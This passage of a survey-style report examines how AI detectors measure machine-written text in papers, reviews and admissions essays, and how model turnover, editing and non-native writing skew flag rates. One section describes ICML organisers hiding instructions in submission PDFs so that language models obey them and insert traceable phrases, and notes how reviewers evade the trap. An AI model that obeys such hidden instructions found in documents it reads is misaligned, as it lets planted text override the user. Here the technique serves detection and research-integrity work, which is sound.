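| Machine learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computation and language | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Information retrieval | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Computer vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Robotics | 3.7% | 6.7% |

Subfields with more review papers tend to have more generated ones, with a correlation of 0.89. Computers and society is far ahead on both measures, and without it the correlation among the other nine subfields falls to about 0.65. Computation and language, where researchers study language models, is near the bottom of the list. These researchers may use models less for writing or be better at removing the traces.

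### Abstracts and whole papers

The abstract is the easiest part of a paper to have a model write. Elazar and Antoniak defend relying on abstracts by arguing that a fully generated paper will have a generated abstract too, so their method would overestimate the use of models but miss few fully generated papers. To measure the overestimate, they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 249 (58%). The share was 59% for ordinary papers and 51% for review papers.

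For 2025, requiring Pangram to flag the full text as well as the abstract cut the rate from 43.3% to 26% for review papers and from 23.3% to 16% for the others. The researchers never checked the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts, so the lower rates exclude papers whose authors wrote the abstract by hand and generated the rest. The share of papers with a flagged full text could therefore be higher.

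Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, describes how Pangram ran its own detector on the full text of about 19,000 ICLR 2026 submissions. The software split each paper into segments, scored each segment and reported the percentage it classed as AI-generated. It classed more than half of the content as AI-generated in 9% of submissions and another 61% of submissions as mostly human-written, which leaves about 30% in between. It classed several hundred papers as entirely AI-generated, though the organisers had already removed some others.

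The 9% for ICLR and the 23.3% for ordinary computer science papers come from the same year and the same company's technology. The fields and detector versions differ, but the difference in what was counted probably matters more. If an author has a model rewrite only the abstract, the paper is included in a count of flagged abstracts but not in a count of papers that are more than half generated.

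Because ICLR allowed disclosed drafting and Emi did not compare the flagged papers with their disclosures, the 9% is not a rate of misconduct.

### Reviews at ICLR 2026

Pangram sorted ICLR peer reviews into five categories: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as something other than fully human. The 21% figure is closer to a measure of dishonesty, because ICLR let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar, but having one write an entire review could break the conference's code of ethics.

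Pangram has a commercial interest in such results, and Emi ends the post by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But the company published its results for every paper and review, so authors and reviewers can look up their own. It also tested the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and the detector labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully generated.

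If those rates also held for 2026, false positives would be far too rare to affect the 21%. Emi concedes that some of the conference papers used for a similar check were in the detector's training data, and does not say whether the old reviews were. A bigger gap in the test is that reviews from 2022 can show how often Pangram mistakes human writing for machine writing, but not how often it mistakes a heavily polished review for a generated one. ICLR's rule depends on the difference between polished and generated reviews. The 21% may include careful assessments that reviewers wrote themselves and asked a model to fix the English in, and may miss reviews that they generated entirely and then reworked.

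### A ban and a check: admissions essays

Student writing is harder to obtain than conference papers, and the best example of counting flagged documents with a proper check uses application essays from outside computer science. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. From 2023, applicants also had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

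The researchers used GPTZero, which labels a text as AI-written, human or mixed and gives a confidence level. The AI-written label includes human drafts that a model has rewritten. This programme's rules also forbid such rewriting, so in this case the broad label does not combine allowed and forbidden use.

Isley and colleagues tested labels on essays from before ChatGPT and kept only labels that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. Their main definition flagged an applicant if the detector labeled at least one essay AI-written with high confidence. It flagged 0.7% of applicants in 2020, 0.5% in 2021 and 1.4% in 2022, when the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 it flagged 56.1% of applicants overall, with rates of 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones.

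Other definitions gave different answers:

| What counts as use | Applicants, 2020 to 2022 | Applicants, 2025 | Essays, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, AI-written, high confidence | 0.5% to 1.4% | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero, AI-written or mixed, any confidence | 4.7% to 6.8% | 75.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram, AI-written | 0.2% to 0.5% | 45.9% | 23.2% |
| Pangram, AI-written or mixed | 6.3% to 11.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% |

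The choice of definition changes these figures much more than correcting for false positives does. With the highest false positive rate in each row and no allowance for misses, the estimates under the four definitions still range from 46% to 74% of applicants. The trend also depends on the definition. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that Pangram labelled AI-written rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, but the share it labelled either AI-written or mixed fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Applicants may have moved from partial to complete generation, or newer models may have made mixed essays harder to detect.

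The flag rate depends on whether essays or applicants are counted. If the flags had fallen at random, a rate of 29.4% per essay would have put at least one flag on about 82% of applicants with five essays. The actual figure was 56.1% because the flags were concentrated among fewer applicants, who had between two and three flagged essays each on average. False positives also add up across an applicant's essays. The main definition wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays in 2022 but 1.4% of applicants, so any correction to the applicant figure has to use the 1.4% rate.

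Before the final count, the researchers removed headers and the text of the essay questions from the files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

Isley and colleagues could not measure how many generated essays the detectors missed, and they consider their 56% estimate conservative. That seems right as an estimate of forbidden use, since the main definition leaves out mixed essays and the programme banned all AI help. But applicants to a competitive programme have unusual incentives, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for lab reports in a computer science course.

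### When two detectors disagree

GPTZero also flagged more than Pangram in a set of research abstracts. *The rising tide pt1* (2026), a blog post by a physics researcher, gives verdicts from both detectors for quantum physics abstracts that authors posted to arXiv in April 2026:

| | GPTZero: AI | GPTZero: human |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: AI | 373 | 21 |
| Pangram: human | 225 | 847 |

Pangram flagged 394 of these 1,466 abstracts (27%), and GPTZero flagged 598 (41%). The two detectors agreed on 83% of the abstracts, but GPTZero's prevalence figure is about 1.5 times Pangram's.

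If neither detector ever flags human writing, every abstract that either one flags is machine-written, so the prevalence is at least 42% and Pangram misses more than a third of the cases. If all of GPTZero's additional flags are mistakes, the prevalence could be as low as 27%, plus whatever both detectors missed. The blogger leans towards the second explanation because Pangram has a reputation for few false positives. Epoch's test supports the first, because GPTZero flagged no human scientific writing there either. The detectors may also separate editing from generation at different points, in which case many of the 225 disputed abstracts are human drafts that a model rewrote.

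The rise over time is easier to defend than either detector's absolute flag rate. If a detector had memorised old arXiv abstracts as human, its flag rate would jump suddenly where its training data ended. Pangram's flag rate for these physics abstracts instead rose gradually, mostly from the middle of 2024, and GPTZero's followed a similar path at a higher level.

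## Why a detector's error rates change

The rise in flagged physics abstracts is good evidence of growing use of language models only if the detectors' error rates stayed the same. But a detector's false positive rate depends on whose writing it scores, and its true positive rate depends on which model produced the text and what the writer asked for. The detector also changes as companies replace old versions.

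### New models

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured what happens when writers move to newer models. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had each one rewritten by 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model condensed the abstract to bullet points and then expanded them, the same method Liang's group used to make its machine sample of research papers.

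Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors on pairs of human and rewritten abstracts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on had a median true positive rate of 99.9%. In practice, people start using a new model before anyone has trained a detector on its output. To imitate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

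A detector's accuracy can hold through several model releases and then drop sharply at the next, rather than declining steadily as the detector ages. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. Updating a detector can also make it miss older text. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which is a problem for any study that covers several years of papers.

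The likely reason is vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of each pair of versions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P_w log₂(P_w/M_w) + ½ Σ Q_w log₂(Q_w/M_w)

Here M_w is the average of P_w and Q_w, and the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if every word is as frequent in one version's text as in the other's, and 1 if the two share no words. The further apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (correlation −0.85). This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that newer models have dropped many of the words older models used unusually often. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed more from their closest predecessors than any other versions did.

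Training on every version can still leave high error rates. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged about 1%. (If the detectors' errors had been independent, the combination would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.) A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

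Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, so nearly all its errors were misses. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. If authors in both fields had a model rewrite 40% of their abstracts, Pangram would flag about 29% in the social sciences and 22% in the health sciences, and social scientists would appear to use models more often.

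In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, Pangram caught all 99 passages that models wrote from a plain prompt. Those passages were longer than most abstracts, came from other models and did not start from a human text. Any of these differences could have affected the detection rate, and neither test shows which did. The PNAS results cover only one journal and one kind of rewriting. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, and its successor may have different error rates.

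Deliberate disguise lowers detection further, and error rates from undisguised samples make no allowance for it.

### A falling flag rate with no change in behaviour

Suppose that 40% of papers contain model-written text, year after year. A detector flags 1% of human papers and catches 99% of those written with the model that everyone uses. The flag rate is then

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 40.2%

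Half the users now move to a new model, and the detector catches only 3.8% of their papers. The flag rate becomes

0.20 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.038 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 21.2%

It has almost halved, although just as many authors use a model as before. Correcting for detector errors doesn't help if the correction uses the old error rates:

| Users who have moved to the new model | Flag rate | Estimate corrected with the old error rates | True prevalence |
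|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A quarter | 31% | 30% | 40% |
| Half | 21% | 21% | 40% |
| All | 2% | 1% | 40% |

When half the people have switched models, the detector's true positive rate is about 51%, the average of its rates for the two models. Correcting with that figure gives 40% again, but calculating the figure requires knowing how many people have switched.

A change of models can also hide a rise in use. If true prevalence grew from 40% to 60% while half the users switched, the flag rate would still fall, from 40% to 31%. If the company then retrains its detector to catch both models, the flag rate in the original example rises from 21% back to about 40%, and use appears to have nearly doubled even though it has not changed.

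The example uses the worst result that Nakajima and Mizuno found. If the detector had caught 95.4% of the new model's text, the median for the 18 versions without a collapse, the flag rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. But the flag rate can also change a lot with a commercial detector such as Pangram. With Pangram's results, if everyone used GPT-5 and then half switched to Muse-Glimmer, the flag rate would drop from 37% to 23%.

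Pangram labelled fewer of the admissions essays studied by Isley and colleagues as AI-written or mixed in 2025 than in 2024. A change of models might also explain this drop. To distinguish that from a real fall in AI use, researchers would need to test the detector each year on new samples from the models in use that year. As an early warning, Nakajima and Mizuno suggest measuring each new model's vocabulary, which requires only a set of its rewrites.

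### Editing and generation

Many rules let people use a model to polish their writing but not to generate it. A detector uses only the finished text, and polishing can leave much the same traces in it as generating it does.

Saha and colleagues tested whether Pangram, GPTZero and three open-source detectors could distinguish AI-polished peer reviews from AI-generated ones. They told models to polish old human reviews without changing the content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. In their harder test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI and GPTZero 3.4%. For reviews that no model had touched, the rates were 0% and 1%. Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, so an "AI" label implies that a model wrote the whole review, and a reviewer who only polished their text, as the rules allowed, could be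 accused of generating all of it.

The risk of a false accusation depended on which model polished the review. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. GPTZero's figures were 1.3% and 9.2%. Saha and colleagues also trained a classifier on reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data covered every model, and 11.5% of those polished by Qwen when Qwen was left out of that data. A new model can therefore lead to more false accusations as well as more misses.

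A detector's error rate also depends on what the writing tool was asked to do. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled none of the results as AI and 11 as mixed. But when a prompt to polish a review included the paper being reviewed, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, the model sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI. It gave the same label to 93% of the reviews that models had expanded from a person's key points.

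Saha and colleagues therefore argue that Pangram's figure of 21% for fully generated reviews at ICLR 2026 may be too high. Even if all the other reviewers had strictly polished their reviews, an error rate of 3.1% would account for less than three of the 21 percentage points. Reviews expanded from reviewers' own notes are a much larger source of uncertainty, since Pangram labels nearly all of them as fully generated. The 3.1% error rate also applies only to short texts. Pangram scores a full paper in many segments, and the organisers of the NeurIPS position track ran their own tests on full papers.

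Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found much higher rates for research abstracts. They collected 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015 and others from 2023 to 2025, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword each one. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Of the 83 recent computer science abstracts, Pangram flagged 70% and GPTZero 36%.

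Karr and colleagues treat this rewording as a stand-in for the light editing that many guidelines allow, but they asked the model for more than that. They told it to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something. They acknowledge that this is closer to light rewriting than to correcting grammar.

Even small corrections can trigger a flag. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, report that Pangram 4, a newer version, flagged 55% of human essays after a model had made minor corrections and 94% after a model had rewritten them without changing the content.

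| Human text edited by a model | Source | What counts as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished peer reviews | Saha and colleagues | AI label | 3% | 3% |
| Polished peer reviews | Saha and colleagues | AI or mixed label | 25% | 90% |
| Reworded abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | Karr and colleagues | Score of at least 0.5 | 64% | 38% |
| Reworded abstracts, 2023 to 2025 | Karr and colleagues | Score of at least 0.5 | 80% | 49% |
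| Essays with minor corrections | Rajendhran and colleagues | Three labels reduced to AI or human | 55% | Not reported |

These studies used different prompts, models, kinds of text and versions of Pangram, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the spread from 3% to 80%. But researchers can't simply use one of these numbers to correct a flag rate for edited text. The two companies also classify polished text differently. In the second row, Pangram called three-quarters of the polished reviews human, while GPTZero called most of them mixed. Under a total ban, Pangram would miss most of the polishing that GPTZero caught.

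As with the edited reports in the invented class, whether a flag is an error depends on the rule about model use. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts. That figure is a true positive rate if all model wording is banned, but a rate of wrongful accusations if rewording is allowed. Karr and colleagues warn against combining the two interpretations in one set of error rates.

Rajendhran and colleagues tried to detect who supplied a document's ideas rather than who wrote its words, which is closer to what many teachers care about. Their program reduces a document to an outline and classifies the outline. They tested it on documents that models wrote from increasingly detailed human plans. The program flagged 95% of documents when the model received only a topic and 7% when it received a full human outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents based on full outlines. But the program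 was far from reliable in the opposite case, recognising the ideas as AI-generated in only 68% of 50 stories that people wrote themselves from a model's plans.

### Why flags on recent papers are not false positives

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Karr and colleagues' 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the originals from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Of the 83 computer science abstracts in that later group, Pangram flagged eight (9.6%) and GPTZero flagged five (6.0%).

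These flag rates probably include some recent abstracts written with a model's help, so they shouldn't be called false positive rates. A flag rate depends on prevalence and the detector's two error rates, and it can't determine all three. Pangram's 9.6% for computer science could mean that nobody used a model and the detector wrongly flagged 9.6% of abstracts. It could also mean that 14% of authors used a model and the detector caught 70% of their abstracts, as it did with the reworded ones, with no false positives. The clean result on older abstracts makes the second explanation more plausible. It doesn't rule out some false positives, because people's own writing may have changed since 2015, partly through reading text that models wrote.

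The same uncertainty affects comparisons between fields. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which could mean that the detector is biased against the humanities. But it flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so a constant bias against the field's style probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

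To measure false positives on current writing, researchers need text written under observation. The 50 stories in Rajendhran and colleagues' study nearly meet this requirement. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty wrote them in person, to reduce the chance that anyone used a model for the wording. Pangram 4 flagged four of the stories (8%). That is much higher than its usual rate on old texts, but the sample is small, and outlines written by a model may have influenced the wording. The result justifies larger tests, but it can't serve as an estimate for lab reports or papers.

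### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence of bias dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written.

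Liang and colleagues attributed this to perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Text written by a model tends to have low perplexity, and so does text by people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the average flag rate rose from 5% to 57%. This supports their explanation, though having a model edit the text could itself have contributed to the flags.

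The study was important, but its results don't describe current detectors. Most of the seven detectors it tested were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, later reported that its own detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

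Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero on 72 abstracts published by 2021, a third of them from computing journals. Half had authors in English-speaking countries. GPTZero flagged none of them, but zero out of 36 in each group is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 8%.

The admissions essays also suggest that the old gap has shrunk. Under Isley and colleagues' main definition, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of applicants before ChatGPT came into use. The 2025 rates imply that about 57% of applicants were international. If the share was similar in earlier years, then even if every false flag went to an international applicant, their false positive rate was at most about 2.5%. Bias against essays written without AI therefore can't explain why GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic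 ones in 2025.

Detectors may still flag non-native authors more often than native authors after a model has edited their writing. When Pratama had two models improve the abstracts' readability, GPTZero scored a quarter of the results from non-native authors as 100% AI, compared with 11% of those from native authors. A model may change more of the wording in drafts with more awkward phrases. But the sample was small, and Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of polished letters to a dermatology journal, regardless of the authors' language background.

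A detector that flags edited texts at the same rate whoever wrote them can still put non-native writers at greater risk of a false accusation, because they have more reason to ask a model for help with their English. Suppose a rule allows authors to polish their papers with a model, and a detector flags 3% of polished papers and no others. If 70% of non-native authors and 35% of native authors polish their papers, 2.1% of non-native authors and about 1% of native authors will be falsely accused.

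Human editing can also raise or lower the false positive rate, depending on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared non-native authors' manuscripts before and after professional editing. On 104,752 pairs from before 2023, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%.

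The extreme rates are partly due to the threshold, which Park and colleagues kept the same for all 13 detectors and didn't adjust for academic writing. When Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold using old peer reviews, the detector flagged only 0.2% of other human-written reviews. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results show that style affects scores but don't measure bias between native and non-native speakers.

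Autistic writers may also be at higher risk of false accusations, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites only anecdotal evidence for this.

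## Evidence that does not depend on writing style

Word counts and detectors go wrong when people and language models write alike. Hidden instructions and nonexistent citations provide evidence that doesn't depend on style. A reviewer who can't see an instruction hidden in a paper has no reason to follow it, so a review that follows it suggests that a language model was used. Searching indexes can reveal citations to articles that don't exist.

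### Hidden instructions

The organisers of ICML 2026 added hidden text to the PDF of every submission, instructing language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They hid instructions in white text on a white page and in a font whose characters look like different letters on screen. In their tests, one kind of planted phrase, a made-up citation, appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews on average. When another model paraphrased reviews containing planted phrases, over 94% kept them.

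Organisers could instead look for a phrase that was rare in old reviews, but a reviewer who happened to favour it would then face an accusation every time. Rao and colleagues have the organisers draw the phrases at random for each paper, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how people write. ICML's dictionary had 170,000 phrases. If a person's review happens to contain m of them, the probability that it contains both of the phrases drawn for that paper is

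m(m − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

The probability of a match is about one in 320 million for a review with ten of the phrases, and still only about one in three million for a review with a hundred.

The simplest mark Rao and colleagues tested was one of 1,200 possible openings for a review, which about eight in 10,000 human reviews could match by chance. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues give a probability of 0.0001 that ICML's pairs of phrases wrongly flagged even one review under the no-use rule. That figure covers only chance matches. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it, and some flagged reviewers later wrote to the organisers to admit the violation.

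The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use models but had used them in 795 reviews. Fifty-one of them had used a model in more than half of their reviews. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the reviewers were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. The rejections punished misconduct in reviewing and are not evidence that a model wrote any of the papers.

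A flag proves that the reviewer used a model at some point while writing the review. It doesn't show whether the model supplied the opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* exempts inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Such use is unlikely to explain many flags, because a grammar checker that processes only the review never receives the instructions hidden in the paper.

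### From 795 reviews to a rate

The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the no-use rule, according to Kim and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues give a figure of about 1%, but they divide by all reviews, including those by people whom the conference allowed to use models. Those reviews could not count as violations, so the right denominator is the number of reviews under the no-use rule. The organisers' post doesn't give that number, but the 1.5% figure implies that it was roughly 53,000.

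The share of reviewers caught is higher than the share of reviews caught, because most of those reviewers broke the rule in only some of their reviews. If each reviewer wrote four or five reviews, the rule covered about 11,000 to 13,000 people, and the organisers caught 4% or 5% of them.

These rates don't correct for misses. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time, but that figure applies only when a model has received the PDF and nobody has edited its answer. A reviewer could avoid detection by pasting in the paper's text without the hidden part, asking for help without supplying the paper, or deleting an odd phrase. News of the trap was public for almost the whole reviewing period. The organisers think they may have caught only some of the most careless users, who uploaded the file and pasted the answer straight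 into the form.

Suppose that half of the reviewers who used a model gave it the PDF, and a quarter of those left the model's wording unchanged. The true positive rate would be 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%. With almost no false positives, a flag rate of 1.5% would then mean that reviewers used a model for 15% of reviews. Both fractions are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real values, so 1.5% is only a minimum.

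The result is also a minimum for the reviewers under the no-use rule. It can't be extended to reviewers in general, because ICML never assigned that rule to reviewers who strongly preferred to use models.

### References to papers that do not exist

A language model that doesn't look up its sources can combine real researchers, a plausible title and a well-known conference into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references were false. Some false references are entirely invented, while others attach the wrong authors to a real title.

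The best-known counts come from GPTZero, which sells a reference-checking tool as well as its detector. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 false references. Their post gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, or about 1.1%. The share is 1.0% if the denominator is all 5,290 accepted papers, as in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Some of the references were obviously false, with authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and one paper contained at least 13 of the 100.

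In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review. Their tool flagged 90, and they confirmed by hand that 50 of them, or 17% of the papers scanned, had false references. They don't explain how they chose the 300. If those papers were typical, about 3,300 of the conference's 20,000 submissions would have had false references, but GPTZero predicted that it would find only hundreds.

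ICLR's records also make 17% look too high. The conference rejected every paper in which its organisers confirmed a false reference, but it desk-rejected only 779 submissions, or 4%, for all reasons combined. It gives no separate figure for rejections over references. Authors withdrew another 5,042 submissions, some of which may have had false references, and the organisers' check may have missed false references in other papers.

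### Ordinary mistakes and the baseline

Most references that software can't find are not false. ICLR's system flagged references to real papers because authors had translated the titles into English, so at least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked 2,950 papers by hand and found 295 with a false reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) confirmed as false only 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers. Apparent mismatches often came from errors in the publisher's database rather than in the papers.

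False references also existed before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cited a non-existent paper in another conference's 2021 proceedings. They also found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for a real paper, and traced the error to a website's button for copying references. In their audit of 56,381 papers, between 0.76% and 0.98% had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, only 0.7 percentage points above the earlier average.

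| Papers | Audit | Earlier share with a false reference | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AI and security conferences | Xu and colleagues | 0.76% to 0.98% (2020 to 2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Three language processing conferences | Sakai and colleagues | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Main computing education symposium | Denny and colleagues | None confirmed (2021 to 2024) | 2.3% (2026) |

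All three rows show an increase, but the differences between them are not good evidence that one part of computer science is more careless than another, because the definitions differed and the searches were incomplete. Xu and colleagues' figures include some real papers cited under a badly wrong title, whereas Denny and colleagues counted a reference only if it contained information they could show to be invented. Sakai and colleagues, for example, checked only references that mentioned arXiv or certain language processing conferences.

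Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a baseline on a much larger scale in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. After several rounds of matching, they couldn't find a small share of the titles. This share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat the earlier level as the normal rate of mistakes and obscure sources, and attribute only the later increase to language models.

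By August 2025 the increase in unmatched references on arXiv had reached 0.39% of all references, and computer science was among the fields with higher rates. The arXiv papers averaged about 30 references, so 0.39% is roughly one false reference for every eight or nine papers. This estimate doesn't identify which references are false. For example, if the unmatched share rises from 1% to 1.4%, only two in seven unmatched references are part of the increase.

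The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the affected papers therefore had largely real reference lists, so a few completely fabricated papers can't explain the rise in false references.

Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because they looked only for titles that do not exist. Of the 30 false references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title and at least some invented authors, so a check of titles alone would miss them.

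In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in PubMed Central. They scanned papers from January 2023 onwards, according to an extract from their letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The audit therefore has no baseline from before ChatGPT's release. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

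These rates are probably far too low. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and estimated how many of their flags were correct but not how many false references they missed. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the exclusion may have removed many of the references they were looking for. In the same archive, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 1.4 percentage points, more than six times Topaz's rate for 2025.

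### What a false reference proves

A false reference shows that the authors didn't check it, but it is weaker evidence that they used a model, because they may have copied it from another paper or a search engine. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of untraceable works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them. Even an author who searches Google Scholar can therefore end up citing a false reference that a model generated for someone else.

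An incorrect reference does not show that a model wrote the paper. In *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the NeurIPS board said that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The citing paper's content could then be sound. This plausibly explains some cases, since 41.5% of the 94 researchers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed paste in formatted references without checking them. But 13 of the 75 who used AI also admitted citing papers that it had suggested and they had not read, which is a more serious failing than a formatting mistake.

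The rate of false references is a poor guide to the rate of model use because it also depends on the quality of the tools and on how carefully people check. Suppose 40% of authors use a model to find references, one in ten of these authors gets a false reference, and half of those who get one fail to notice. The share of papers with a false reference is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2%. If use rises to 60% while better tools halve the risk of a false reference, the share falls to 1.5%.

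The rates of model wording and false references have followed different paths. Model wording in computer science abstracts began to increase about five months after ChatGPT's release. False references rose fastest from the middle of 2024, more than a year later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by then authors had begun using models to search the literature as well as to write. The levels differ even more. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model assistance in 77% of open-access biomedical papers from 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in about 0.2%.

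Counts from published papers also leave out manuscripts that moderators and reviewers rejected. Among manuscripts that arXiv rejected, the estimated share of references that were false reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the false references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

An author who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it closely can leave in a remark meant for the user, such as an offer to revise the paragraph. Such a remark is stronger evidence of model use than a false reference, because people have little reason to write one themselves. The main exception is a paper about chatbots that quotes one. Such papers are common in computer science, so somebody has to read each remark in context.

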